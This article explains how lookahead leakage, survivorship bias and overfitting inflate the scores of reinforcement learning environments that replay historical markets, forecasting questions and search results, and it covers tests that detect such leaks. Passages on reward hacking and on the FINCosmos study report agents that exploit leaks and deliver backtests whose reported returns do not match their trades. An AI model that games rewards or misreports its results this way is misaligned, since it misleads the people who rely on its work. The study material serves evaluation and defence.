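# Lookahead leakage and overfitting in reinforcement learning environments built from historical data

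## How historical replay environments work and why their scores can mislead

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and reward. The program, or agent, observes a situation (the state), picks an action, and receives a number (the reward) that measures how the action turned out. It then observes a new state, and the cycle repeats until the run, or episode, ends. The agent picks its actions using a rule called its policy, now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per episode. The environment is the code outside the agent that holds the state, carries out the actions and computes the reward.

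A historical replay environment steps through recorded data and computes rewards from what actually happened, while the agent acts as if it were living through the period. Developers use these environments for agents that invest or forecast, because no set of rules can generate next year's share prices or election results the way the rules of chess can generate a game. Traders have long tested strategies on past data in the same way, and they call such a test a backtest. A good score can mislead because the agent had information from after the moment it had to decide, or because it fitted chance events in the one history that was recorded.

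### From a price table to an environment

Trading provides the clearest example. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022) build a market in the style of FinRL, an open-source family of trading environments. The state at time $t$ consists of cash $b_t$, holdings $h_t$, prices $p_t$ and indicators $f_t$, such as trading volume and trend measures. With ten currencies and six indicators for each, the state has 81 numbers. The action $a_t$ is the amount of each currency to buy (positive) or sell (negative).

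Three functions do the work. *Reset* puts the clock back to the start date and gives the agent its starting capital and no holdings. *Step* carries out the trade at the recorded price, then looks up the next row of the table:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - p_t^\top a_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + a_t$$

The *reward* function takes the change in the value of the portfolio, $v_t = b_t + p_t^\top h_t$, and subtracts a transaction fee $c_t$, which Gort and colleagues set at 0.3% of the value traded:

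$$r_t = v_{t+1} - v_t - c_t$$

Putting the step equations into the reward equation simplifies it to

$$r_t = (p_{t+1} - p_t)^\top h_{t+1} - c_t$$

Apart from the fee, the agent's reward is the next price change multiplied by the number of shares it holds. In an example on FinRL Contest's *Environment* page, an agent with 100,000 dollars in cash and ten shares priced at 200 dollars buys five more, and the price rises to 201. Cash falls to 99,000 dollars, the fifteen shares gain a dollar each, and the reward is 15. The 0.1% fee specified on the same page would reduce the reward by one dollar.

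The whole table is in memory from the start, so only correct indexing prevents an agent deciding at row $t$ from seeing row $t+1$. The prices are also the same in every episode. The agent's trades change its cash and holdings but never the next row, and after the last row *reset* returns it to the same start date, so it may go through the same period hundreds of times.

Small design choices can matter too. In Hugging Face's *FinRL Environment*, a packaged version of the same loop, each observation includes the current trading date. A small network that starts from random weights can do little with the date, but a language model trained on that year's news may use it to recall what happened next.

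### Questions, seasons and repositories

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same loop to questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on real events. Its environment has 2,113 training questions and 265 test questions, all already resolved. Each episode presents one question and a cutoff date. The agent has up to ten turns to search the web, read pages and pull economic data from before the cutoff, and must then submit a probability $p$. The reward is $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise.

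Other designs let time pass within the episode. *FutureSim* (2026) advances one day at a time and lets the agent search the news only up to the simulated date. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), the agent returns to the same question at several fixed dates. *ForecastGym* (2026) also freezes the evidence, so every run reads the same record, and compares this with a trader's backtest on recorded market data. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) replays a season of English football matchday by matchday, with real results and bookmakers' odds.

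Replay environments can also be built from software history. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe tasks that set a code repository to an old commit (a saved state of the code) with a failing test suite. The agent has to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests. The problem and usually the tests come from the historical record, but the agent may write a fix quite different from the original one.

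### Why developers want them, and who sells them

These environments are appealing largely because nobody has to judge the answers. In Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues' *Future-as-Label* (2026), later events supply the label for each forecast, with no human annotation. Grady and colleagues likewise compute rewards from match results and odds, without a language model as grader. This removes one familiar weakness, since models in training find ways to get high scores from a grader without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees said they cared most about robustness against such reward hacking.

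Historical data is also plentiful, and a developer can build several tasks from the same event. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 Polymarket events by asking for a forecast at several dates before each event closed. Another advantage is that forecasts and trades rarely become too easy to learn from, because the outcome stays uncertain even for a good forecaster. In the training methods that labs commonly use, a model learns by comparing better and worse attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task it always or never solves.

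Demand for training environments in general has grown quickly. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by the news site The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Their interviewees mostly put the price of a single task between $200 and $2,000 and described contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter. Specialised startups and older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge sell environments, and the labs build some of their own.

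Selling financial environments is now a business in its own right. Halluminate's chief executive says that four of the five leading closed-source American labs pay for the company's financial environments (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million, Counts Four Top U.S. AI Labs*). The company's August benchmark consists of 88 tasks modelled on anonymised private-equity deals. The deals are real, but practising professionals wrote and reviewed the tasks, so the benchmark is similar to a replay environment but not a pure example of one.

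Koliseum, which the New York startup Kimpton sells to labs, is closer to the pure type. Kimpton's entry in a directory by the startup investor Y Combinator (2026) describes it as a set of "point-in-time financial environments". Point-in-time data are stored as they stood on each date. The entry also says that Kimpton's founders, who used to run a quantitative fund, learned to trust "live results over historical fit", although the company sells historical environments. Another Y Combinator directory page (2026) lists EdotEnv, a two-person company that works with frontier labs and treats markets as research environments. None of these sources gives a figure for replay environments alone, so their share of the market is unknown.

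Buyers and readers mostly see the scores. *Standard Market Environments for Financial Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, reports higher annual returns than the Dow Jones index in both its stock environments, and higher returns than all three comparison strategies in both its cryptocurrency environments. Whether such results are evidence about next year's performance depends on how the agent achieved them.

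### Leakage and overfitting

The information set at a given past moment is everything available to a decision-maker at that moment. Ye and colleagues write it as $\mathcal{I}_{\leq \tau}$, the information available on or before date $\tau$. It can only grow, because whatever was public on 1 March is still public on 2 March. A faithful replay gives the agent only all or part of this set. Lookahead leakage is any path by which information from after the moment of decision reaches the agent.

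Suppose a forecasting agent, at a simulated date of 10 June, has to estimate whether two governments will meet by the end of the month. It searches for background and finds an article published in May. In July, an editor added a line about the meeting. The article is still dated May, so it appears to predate the simulated date even though it contains the answer.

In an ordinary backtest such a leak inflates a number. In reinforcement learning it also shapes the agent, because training rewards whatever raises the score. Take the reward of Afifi and colleagues and an event that has a 70% chance on the honest evidence. The best honest forecast is 0.7, and it earns on average

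$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.3^2 - 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.79$$

An agent that has found the outcome submits 0 or 1 and scores a full 1. That difference of 0.21 is very large for this field. Afifi and colleagues' trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.002 in average squared error (0.254 against 0.256), and a leak on one question in a hundred would produce about the same gap if only one of the models used it. Both models had the same tools and filters, which makes a one-sided leak less likely but does not rule it out, since one model may search better than the other. Afifi and colleagues call later information the central threat to the validity of such an environment. Ye and colleagues prove that maximising their reward amounts to gathering better evidence and reporting honest probabilities, but their proof assumes that no outcome leaks.

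Backtest overfitting is a different fault. It means choosing or fitting a strategy to coincidences in the historical data, so that its score does not carry over to new data. Suppose a trading agent trains on the cryptocurrency market from February to April 2022, without ever seeing prices from later than the current step. Over hundreds of replays, it learns to buy one coin whenever trading volume drops below a certain level, because the coin rose all three times this happened. The pattern was a coincidence and disappears in May. Gort and colleagues describe such an agent as "learning these fluctuations as concepts". They add that a researcher who trains many agents with different settings may get lucky with one of them.

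Overfitting and leakage need different checks. A test on later dates will usually reveal the trader's overfitting, because its rule stops working there. The test will not reveal the forecaster's leakage if the later questions go through the same search tool, because the tool will find those answers too. Cleaning the trader's data feed would not help, since it was already clean.

Lookahead leakage and overfitting overlap whenever a policy trains repeatedly on a fixed historical record. By its second pass through February, the policy has already collected rewards in March, so its weights carry traces of what came later. Researchers treat this as overfitting, and it is why an in-sample score, one measured on the data used to fit or choose the agent, is poor evidence of skill. If the agent is a language model pretrained on text about March, however, what it remembers from that text counts as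 leakage. This can also raise its score on a held-out period if its training text covers that period.

The third limit of replay is that the historical record does not respond to the agent's actions, and neither clean data nor a careful choice of agent removes it. In a real market, a large purchase pushes up the price and other traders react, but in a replay they place the same orders they placed on the day. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) warn that a learning agent may come to exploit price histories that would not exist if the market could react. The error depends on the size of the trades. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) points out that replay is exact for an agent that places no orders, and roughly right for small orders if one assumes that they barely disturb the orders that follow. Forecasting questions are mostly unaffected,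 since a private forecast does not change the result of an election.

### How little leakage it takes

Traders commonly summarise a strategy by its Sharpe ratio: the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. It measures gain per unit of fluctuation, and some FinRL environments can use it as the reward. To turn a daily ratio into an annual one, analysts multiply it by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year. (Over independent days the average gain adds up in proportion to the number of days, the standard deviation only in proportion to its square root.)

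Imagine an asset that moves up or down by exactly 1% each day, at random, and a risk-free rate of zero. An agent bets on the direction every morning. With no information it is right half the time, and its expected return is zero. Now let it be right on 55% of days. Its average daily return is $0.55 \times 1\% - 0.45 \times 1\% = 0.1\%$, and the standard deviation is still almost 1% (0.995%, to be exact). The annualised Sharpe ratio is therefore

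$$\frac{0.1}{0.995} \times \sqrt{252} \approx 1.6$$

That is an average gain of about 25% a year, before compounding and fees, from an asset that nobody can predict. A leak could produce this gain if a faulty column in the data revealed the direction on only one day in ten. If the agent guesses on the other nine, it will be right $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 55\%$ of the time. A leak on one day in five raises the share of correct calls to 60% and the ratio to about 3.2.

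Luck can produce the same figure without any leakage of later prices. Over a year of 252 trading days, about 6% of agents that toss a coin every morning will be right on at least 55% of days. Somebody who tries twenty such agents should expect about one to have a Sharpe ratio of roughly 1.6 or higher.

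## Giving the agent only data that existed at each step

A leak on only one trading day in ten is enough to produce a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6, and a builder who checks a few rows by hand will probably miss it. Preventing leaks starts with the dates in the environment's source tables. Most market and company data have one date per row, which usually marks the period the value describes. A replay also needs the date on which someone could first have known the value.

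### Three times for every value

*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) distinguishes a value's reference time, the moment or period it describes, from its availability, the moment it becomes knowable. A company's profit for 2000 describes a period that ended on 31 December, but investors see the figure weeks later. An agent that uses it on 2 January 2001 is looking ahead, even though its row in the data has an earlier date.

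A careful builder also records when the database stored each value. The storage time reveals rows that data suppliers added or corrected long after the event. It can also safely replace a missing publication time, because nobody can store a value before it exists. At worst, the agent sees the value late.

A point-in-time dataset stores each correction as a new row, with its own publication and storage times, instead of overwriting the old one. When the agent requests a value at simulated time $t$, the environment performs an as-of read, which ignores every row that became available after $t$ and returns the most recent of the rest.

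Enron's accounts show why it matters. In Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001), a notice to the US securities regulator dated 8 November 2001, the energy company revised four years of profits:

| Year | Net income as first reported ($ million) | Net income as restated ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 9 |
| 1998 | 703 | 590 |
| 1999 | 893 | 643 |
| 2000 | 979 | 847 |

An as-of read of Enron's profit for 2000 must return $979 million on 1 June 2001 and $847 million on 1 December 2001. Including the first three quarters of 2001, the revision removed $586 million, or about 20% of total profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Reissues Financial Reports*. If a supplier keeps only the revised figures, an agent trading in 2000 sees a 1999 profit 28% lower than the one investors saw, and could learn to avoid Enron well before the news broke.

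Real timestamps are often incomplete, so the builder needs a rule for when the agent can see each item. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) replays three periods of the US stock market with news headlines, and treats a headline as late whenever its timing is in doubt. If a headline has a date but no time, the agent sees it only after that day ends. Wang reads a time with no zone as New York time, so a headline whose time was actually in UTC reaches the agent a few hours late. The agent decides at the market's close, and a headline stamped at exactly that minute waits until the next trading day.

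### How later values get into the table

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, so a data set built from the companies listed today has no rows for it. Leaving out failed companies is called survivorship bias. If no stock in the data ever falls to zero, a trading agent can learn that buying after a steep fall is much safer than it was.

Wang's stock list, which consists of 56 companies that are large today, suggests how large survivorship bias can be. Held in equal amounts, these stocks returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In 2026, when the list was up to date, they returned 11.4% against 12.1%. Equal weighting may account for part of the 2020 gap, but the pattern is what survivorship bias would produce. The list also made the agents' individual trades look better. Over the next twenty trading days, the stocks the agents bought beat the index fund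 by 1.01%, but the stocks they sold also beat it, by 0.94%.

A subtler leak occurs when a builder uses the current members of a stock index. Companies join an index after they have grown, so membership at the end of the test reveals which stocks rose during it. Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann (2008), in *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, found this bias surprisingly large and suspected that it is common, partly because researchers often cannot get an index's membership history. Builders can avoid the bias by using a membership table with entry and exit dates, which keeps failed companies in the data up to their last traded price.

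*FinRL-Meta* (Liu, Xia and colleagues), which presents a library of market environments, lists survivorship bias among three main obstacles to good financial environments. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 1.2% acknowledged survivorship bias, while 26.8% acknowledged lookahead bias. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) looked only at systems that trade in a backtest, simulation or live market, and found that 48 of 80 reported some control for survivorship bias. Kong, Lee and colleagues' review covers many tasks besides trading, which may explain much of the difference.

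Leakage through scaling is easier to overlook. Neural networks train better on inputs of similar size, so builders subtract the average from each column and divide by its standard deviation. If they calculate both over the whole record, the scaled values in every row depend partly on future data. The extreme case is scaling by the lowest and highest price of the period. The agent can then tell from a scaled price of 0 that the price will never be lower in this episode, and from a price of 1 that it will never be higher. Builders can avoid this leakage by calculating the scaling from the training period alone, or from a window that ends at the current step.

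Another error is to trade at a price from before the signal was known. A headline published at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes, has the same date as that day's closing price. Wang tested a simple rule on the 2026 data: buy a stock for one day after the company beats expectations or raises its outlook, and bet on a fall after the opposite. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). When Wang released the headlines at their publication times and traded from the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points under the first method and lost 8.3 under the second.

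The basic trading loop described earlier has a mild form of this fault. The agent observes the price $p_t$ and then trades at $p_t$, although nobody knows a closing price until trading has ended.

The last common error is a window that reaches forward. A moving average centred on today includes days that have not happened yet. Labels carry the same risk. A reward has to look forward, since it measures what the price did next, and this is harmless as long as it stays in the grader. It becomes a leak when the label, or a column derived from it, ends up in the observation. An example is a tag that marks each day as part of a rising or falling market, if somebody assigned the tags after seeing the whole year. (Labels that overlap between training and test data are a separate problem, which depends on how one splits the record.)

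Diagnosis codes in medical records are a clear case of this. Hospitals assign a set of codes to each stay, and researchers have used them to predict outcomes of the same stay, including death. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* points out that hospitals finalise the codes only after discharge. One code is for brain death, which effectively reveals the outcome when the task is to predict whether the patient dies. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two widely used databases of hospital records, come with explicit warnings against using the codes to predict outcomes of the same stay. They also provide no log of when codes changed, so a builder cannot work out afterwards what doctors knew on a given day. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a practical guide, adds that coders typically enter the codes for billing, with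 no record of when a doctor made the diagnosis. The sensible choice is therefore to leave the codes out of the agent's data.

### What a one-row error is worth

In the earlier example, an asset moves up or down by 1% a day at random. Suppose that each evening the agent bets all its capital that the asset will move in the same direction the next day as it did that day. This rule is useless on a random series.

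Correct code multiplies the position chosen at the end of day $t$ by the return of day $t+1$. Suppose the code multiplies it by the return of day $t$ instead. The agent now bets on a move it has already seen, wins 1% every day, and after 250 days its capital has grown by a factor of

$$1.01^{250} \approx 12.0$$

The daily returns do not vary at all, so the Sharpe ratio is infinite. With the index corrected, the agent is right half the time, and its capital changes each day by an average factor of

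$$0.5 \times 1.01 + 0.5 \times 0.99 = 1$$

The expected gain is zero. The whole twelvefold profit came from one wrong row number, and nothing in the code would have crashed.

*When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such errors change backtest results on real prices. It tests 439 US and 186 Chinese large-company stocks in every year from 2016 to 2024. In the clean version, each model ranks the stocks after the close using only trailing data, and the portfolio buys the top tenth at the next day's open. The study then introduces five faults one at a time, keeping the data, model, portfolio rule and trading costs fixed. The table gives the change each fault causes in the annual Sharpe ratio after trading costs of 5 basis points. Ridge regression is a simple linear model, here with a five-day forecast. The last two columns average four families of more complex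 models over five-day and twenty-day forecasts.

| Fault introduced | Ridge, US | Ridge, China | Complex models, US | Complex models, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling features reach three days ahead | +19.43 | +21.70 | +12.10 | +15.68 |
| Full-day data, trade at the same day's open | +21.65 | +26.16 | +12.04 | +15.94 |
| Scaling over the full period | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Links between stocks estimated with later returns | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
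| Full-day data, trade at the same day's close | −0.03 | −0.16 | +0.07 | +0.06 |

The clean Sharpe ratios for ridge regression were 0.68 in the US and 0.84 in China. Two of the five faults, the forward-looking features and the same-day open, made an ordinary strategy look impossibly good, while the other three made almost no difference. For ridge regression, both large effects were positive in all nine years. The two faults also increased US turnover, from 0.75 to 1.17 with the forward-looking features and to 1.70 with the same-day open.

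A fixed momentum rule, which ranks stocks by their past twenty-day return, helps separate the effects of the two large faults. The first fault left the rule's score unchanged because the rule does not use the rolling features. Trading at the same day's open still added 5.41 to its US Sharpe ratio. Even with clean features, the assumed trading price can therefore greatly inflate a score.

The small effects may not carry over to other settings. Zhang and colleagues rank many stocks against each other on the same day, and scaling a column by one constant barely changes the ranking. An agent that decides when to hold a single asset could gain much more from that constant, as the lowest-price example suggests. Trading at the same day's close was harmless for slow signals from daily prices, but Wang's headline rule made all its apparent profit by combining close-to-close trading with news from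 the evening. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their stock lists are not fully point-in-time, so even the clean ratios may be too high, and the differences between paired runs are more reliable than the levels.

### Replacing the future and running again

One test catches many of these errors without anyone having to know where they are. If the agent truly has no access to the future, then changing the future cannot change what it sees or does beforehand. The procedure is:

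1. Freeze the policy's weights, fix the random seed, run an episode, and save every observation and action.
2. Choose a cut time $t$ at which the agent makes a decision. In a copy of the raw data, replace everything with an availability after $t$ by random values, including later corrections and changes in index membership.
3. Rebuild all derived columns from the altered raw data. Old columns left in a cache would hide a leak.
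4. Run again with the same weights and seed. All observations and actions up to and including $t$ must be identical.
5. Repeat with other cut times and other random values.

The weights have to stay frozen because training on an altered record would produce a different policy even without leakage. The reward at the cut is allowed to change, since the reward for an action at $t$ depends on the next price.

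Language models complicate the fourth step because they may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. Wang avoids this problem by feeding the model's recorded replies back into the environment and comparing only the observations, byte for byte. This costs very little because it needs no further calls to the model.

Wang also tested the check by planting 48 leaks, one of each of four kinds in four recorded runs from each of the three market periods. The four kinds were headlines joined by calendar date, the next day's return, headline times shifted four hours early, and some headlines dated three days early. With cuts at 30%, 55% and 80% of each period, the check missed 12 leaks, all in 2026. The agent traded only every fifth day, and none of the 2026 cuts fell on a trading decision, so a leak that lasted one day did not appear in the observations. After Wang moved the cuts to decision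 days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarm on the unmodified environment.

Fonseca gives the idea a formal version. Let $I$ and $I'$ be two complete versions of the data, and write $I \approx_t I'$ if they agree on every value with an availability of $t$ or earlier. Let $d_t(I)$ be the decision at time $t$ given data $I$. The system is free of lookahead if

$$I \approx_t I' \;\Rightarrow\; d_t(I) = d_t(I') \quad \text{for all } t,\, I,\, I'$$

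Computer security has a similar property called non-interference, which means that secret inputs cannot affect public outputs. Fonseca treats the future as the secret input and calls the resulting property temporal non-interference. The definition covers every point in time and every altered future, but the replacement test samples only a few of each. Passing the test is therefore evidence that there is no leakage, but doesn't prove it.

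To get a proof, Fonseca analyses the data pipeline without running it. For each derived value, the program finds the latest availability among all the raw values that could have influenced it. If a ratio combines a price from 5 March with a profit figure published on 7 March, its availability is 7 March. Giving the ratio an earlier label changes nothing, because the program calculates availability from the inputs. It rejects any decision at $t$ that could depend on something available after $t$. A builder without the full system can still give each derived column the latest availability of its inputs.

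On 53 pipelines that Fonseca chose to be hard, the program missed none of 33 planted leaks, while a replacement test missed 18. Some of the missed leaks acted only between the sampled cut times, and others passed a future value through a threshold that the altered data happened not to cross. The program's guarantee came with false alarms, as it rejected 15 of the 20 clean pipelines, including one that subtracted a future value from itself. Because the cases were chosen to be hard, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary pipelines. On pipelines from real market data, the replacement test confirmed four of five leaks and missed one in weekly releases, where the sampled times did not expose the short publication delay.

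Fonseca also shows that no program can certify every pipeline if the content of one value may determine when another becomes available. The check works when the publication schedule alone determines availability, which Fonseca argues is normal in practice, and its running time then grows in proportion to the size of the pipeline. But it applies only to pipelines written in Fonseca's small formal language or faithfully translated into it, so it doesn't cover an ordinary Python backtest.

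### What the tests miss

Both methods rely on correct timestamps. If a supplier has stored Enron's restated 1999 profit with an availability date in early 2000, the figure falls before the cut, so the test leaves it unchanged and finds no difference. The same happens with an old web page that somebody has since edited. The test also misses survivorship bias in a stock list chosen by hand beforehand, because replacing the data doesn't change the list, although it can expose this bias when the environment selects the stocks from the data itself. Neither method can detect leakage through a language model's weights, which are the same in both runs and may contain information from the whole period.

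Placing the cut needs particular care with past prices, because it has to be at the assumed moment of the trade. If the agent trades at the morning's open using the full day's data, a cut at the close does not remove the leak, since the data were available by then. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues made a similar correction for ridge regression, replacing the day's high, low, close and volume with values known at the open. The Sharpe ratio of the faulty version fell by 35.35 in the US and 20.43 in China, while that of the clean version changed only slightly.

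Another test, which takes less work, is to delay every signal by one step, so that the agent acts today on yesterday's observation. In the random-walk example, this delay eliminates the twelvefold gain. Zhang and colleagues' results allow a close comparison on real data, because the clean version uses the same end-of-day information as the same-day-open version but trades one day later. For ridge regression on US stocks, the one-day delay reduced the Sharpe ratio from 22.33 to 0.68.

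The delay test only works well for leaks of about one step. If each observation in the random-walk example had revealed the next three days, the delayed agent would still have data for the next two and make the same twelvefold profit. Leaks from restated accounts and survivor lists also pass easily, since their information stays useful for months. A drop in the score does not prove a leak either, because some legitimate signals fade quickly. For ten heavily covered stocks, Wang found that prices moved 0.40% in the direction of earnings and outlook news within about an hour, and that the remaining gain was too small to distinguish from zero. An agent without leaked data that traded in that first hour would also fail a one-day delay. The test is best used as a quick check of how much of a score depends on exact timing, before putting effort into the replacement test.

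### When agents build their own backtests

Developers increasingly have coding agents build their backtests, and these agents can make any of the same errors. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current agents avoid them. A simulated investor has a trading strategy in mind and reveals its details only when asked. The agent must find data on the web, respect a cutoff date, build the backtest and deliver the results. Programs then check that no row of data is dated after the cutoff, that every trade comes after its signal, and that company figures were public by the date in the backtest when they were used. They also recalculate the reported returns from the delivered trades.

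Four coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, each attempted ten tasks three times. Of the 120 sessions, 25 delivered the strategy the investor wanted. Fifteen of those 25 also kept their data within the cutoff, and 14 of the 15 also avoided lookahead in their trades. None of those 14 delivered trades that reproduced its reported returns.

Of the 120 sessions, 55 passed the cutoff check and 63 passed the lookahead check, counting each check separately. Not every failure was a proven leak, because an agent also fails if it delivers nothing that can be checked. Time pressure also contributed, as 70% of the agents' turns hit the 300-second limit. The zero at the last step is therefore a poor estimate of what these agents could do with more time.

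The results are more worrying for anyone who reviews such work by reading the report. The simulated investor was satisfied in 35 sessions, but in 15 of them the agent had used data from after the cutoff or filled trades before their signal. A language model acting as judge would have accepted 17 of the 35, although all 35 failed at least one programmatic check.

The agents can improve when they get the results of those checks. Cao and colleagues gave Claude Code a memory that lasted between sessions and let it practise with feedback that did not reveal the hidden strategy. It failed every task on the first attempt but eventually passed all ten, taking a median of 34.5 sessions per task.

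## Keeping later information out of questions, search results and files

Accurate timestamps on a price table do little to prevent leakage when an agent works mainly with text. A forecasting agent reads a question and its search results, and a coding agent can open any file in its sandbox, the isolated computer where it works. Any of these can contain later information, even when the environment's tables contain none.

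### Questions that give away their own answers

The way a backtest's questions were chosen can reveal their answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this logical leakage and gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in April 2026, so a set of questions that had all resolved by 2025 could include this one only if she had died, as she did in 2022. An agent that knows how the questions were chosen can therefore answer "no" without knowing anything about her health.

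In reinforcement learning, an agent can learn to exploit the way the builder chose the questions without knowing how they were chosen. Suppose a forecasting site has 1,000 questions asking whether something will happen before 2036, each with a 20% chance of a yes. By 2026, 50 of the events have happened and the other 950 questions are still open. A builder who collects resolved questions gets only those 50, all with the answer yes. If the reward is $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the honest forecast of 0.2 earns 0.36 on each of these questions, while a forecast of 1 earns 1. The agent therefore learns to say yes whenever the deadline is far away. Over all 1,000 questions, always forecasting 1 would earn an average of 0.2, against 0.84 for the honest forecast.

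Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published data sets. In a set from Halawi and colleagues, whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In a set from Tao and colleagues, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%. If an agent without the clue has an average squared error of 0.25 on these questions, using the clue on even 3.8% of a set lowers the agent's overall error by almost 0.01. That is nearly five times the margin by which Afifi and colleagues' forecasting model beat Claude Opus 4.5.

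Questions that a language model writes from later news articles are worse, because their details can give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues tested yes-or-no questions that Dai and colleagues had generated this way. Even weak classifiers, simple programs that pick up shortcuts in the questions, were right more than 80% of the time. News mostly covers things that happened, and the questions repeat its details. One question is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions are this specific, though they admit that the judgement is subjective. Dai and colleagues had added copies of questions, altered to have the opposite answer. This reduces the excess of yes answers, but the data set still contains questions that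 no forecaster would have faced.

Generating questions from the news also leaves some out. A company that closed early in 2025 gets little coverage afterwards, so the generator is unlikely to produce a question about its revenue that autumn. This is a form of survivorship bias, which also affects stock lists.

A builder can prevent logical leakage by keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the time they collected the set. For questions with a deadline, this means filtering by the deadline rather than the resolution date. The Sudan question then stays out until 2036, and a question that resolved early can be included once its deadline has passed.

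Keeping later information out leaves a smaller set of questions with shorter horizons, especially for language models. To avoid testing what a model remembers, a builder wants questions that opened after the model's knowledge cutoff (an unreliable date). If the cutoff is January 2026 and the builder collects resolved questions in December, no question can have a horizon longer than eleven months.

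The deadline rule does not fix questions written from later news. For those, a builder can train a simple classifier on the wording alone and test it on held-out questions. If the classifier does much better than always guessing the more common answer, the wording probably contains clues that a live question would not.

### How often date filters fail

Builders of forecasting environments often give the agent an ordinary search engine with a date filter, such as Google's *before:* operator. The filter relies on the date the search engine has for a page, but the agent then opens the current version of the page.

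*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return later information. It used 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and set each cutoff at the day the question opened. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 searches, and the researchers fetched about 100 pages. Another language model graded every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). On 134 pages that people also graded, the model's grade matched theirs 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

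About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with a major clue, and 41% had at least one that revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's date filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. These figures count a leak on any of 100 pages, so an agent that opens five pages per question will come across fewer leaks. But training rewards the searches that find leaks, so the agent may find them more often as it learns.

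To measure how much the leaks helped, El Lahib and colleagues gave the model gpt-oss-120b different groups of pages for 93 questions from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Each question had at least one page that revealed the answer. The last column shows the average squared error, also called the Brier score. A forecast of 50% on every question would score 0.25.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Squared error |
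|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with a major clue or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

More than 70 clean pages reduced the error by 0.002, while about five leaky ones reduced it by 0.136. The gap would be smaller over a whole question set, because these questions had the worst leaks. Even so, an environment that rewards this model for accuracy would mostly reward it for finding leaks.

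The leaks came about in several ways. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a cutoff in November 2021, the filter let through a missile tracker from 2017 that had been updated with launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose text contained no later information but whose sidebar linked to a story about a launch in December 2023. Checking the date on the page itself doesn't always help. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

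The hardest leak to spot was a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. This suggested that the answer to a question about whether there would be a war by 2024 was no.

Searches with older cutoffs leaked more, since the pages had had longer to change. With cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, over 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. Going further back to get more questions therefore also increases leakage in the search results.

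Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much later information affects the forecast itself. They break the model's written reasoning into single claims and check when each one became public. They then run the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate $\phi_i$, the average change in the prediction's score when claim $i$ is added (its Shapley value). With $\ell_i = 1$ for a claim that became public after the cutoff and 0 otherwise, the leaked share of the reasoning is

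$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

On 827 questions that resolved after the knowledge cutoffs of all three models tested, this share was at most 0.6% without search and between 16.7% and 18.5% with date-filtered search. The models could not have remembered these outcomes, so nearly all of the leakage must have come from the search results.

### Ranking by later importance

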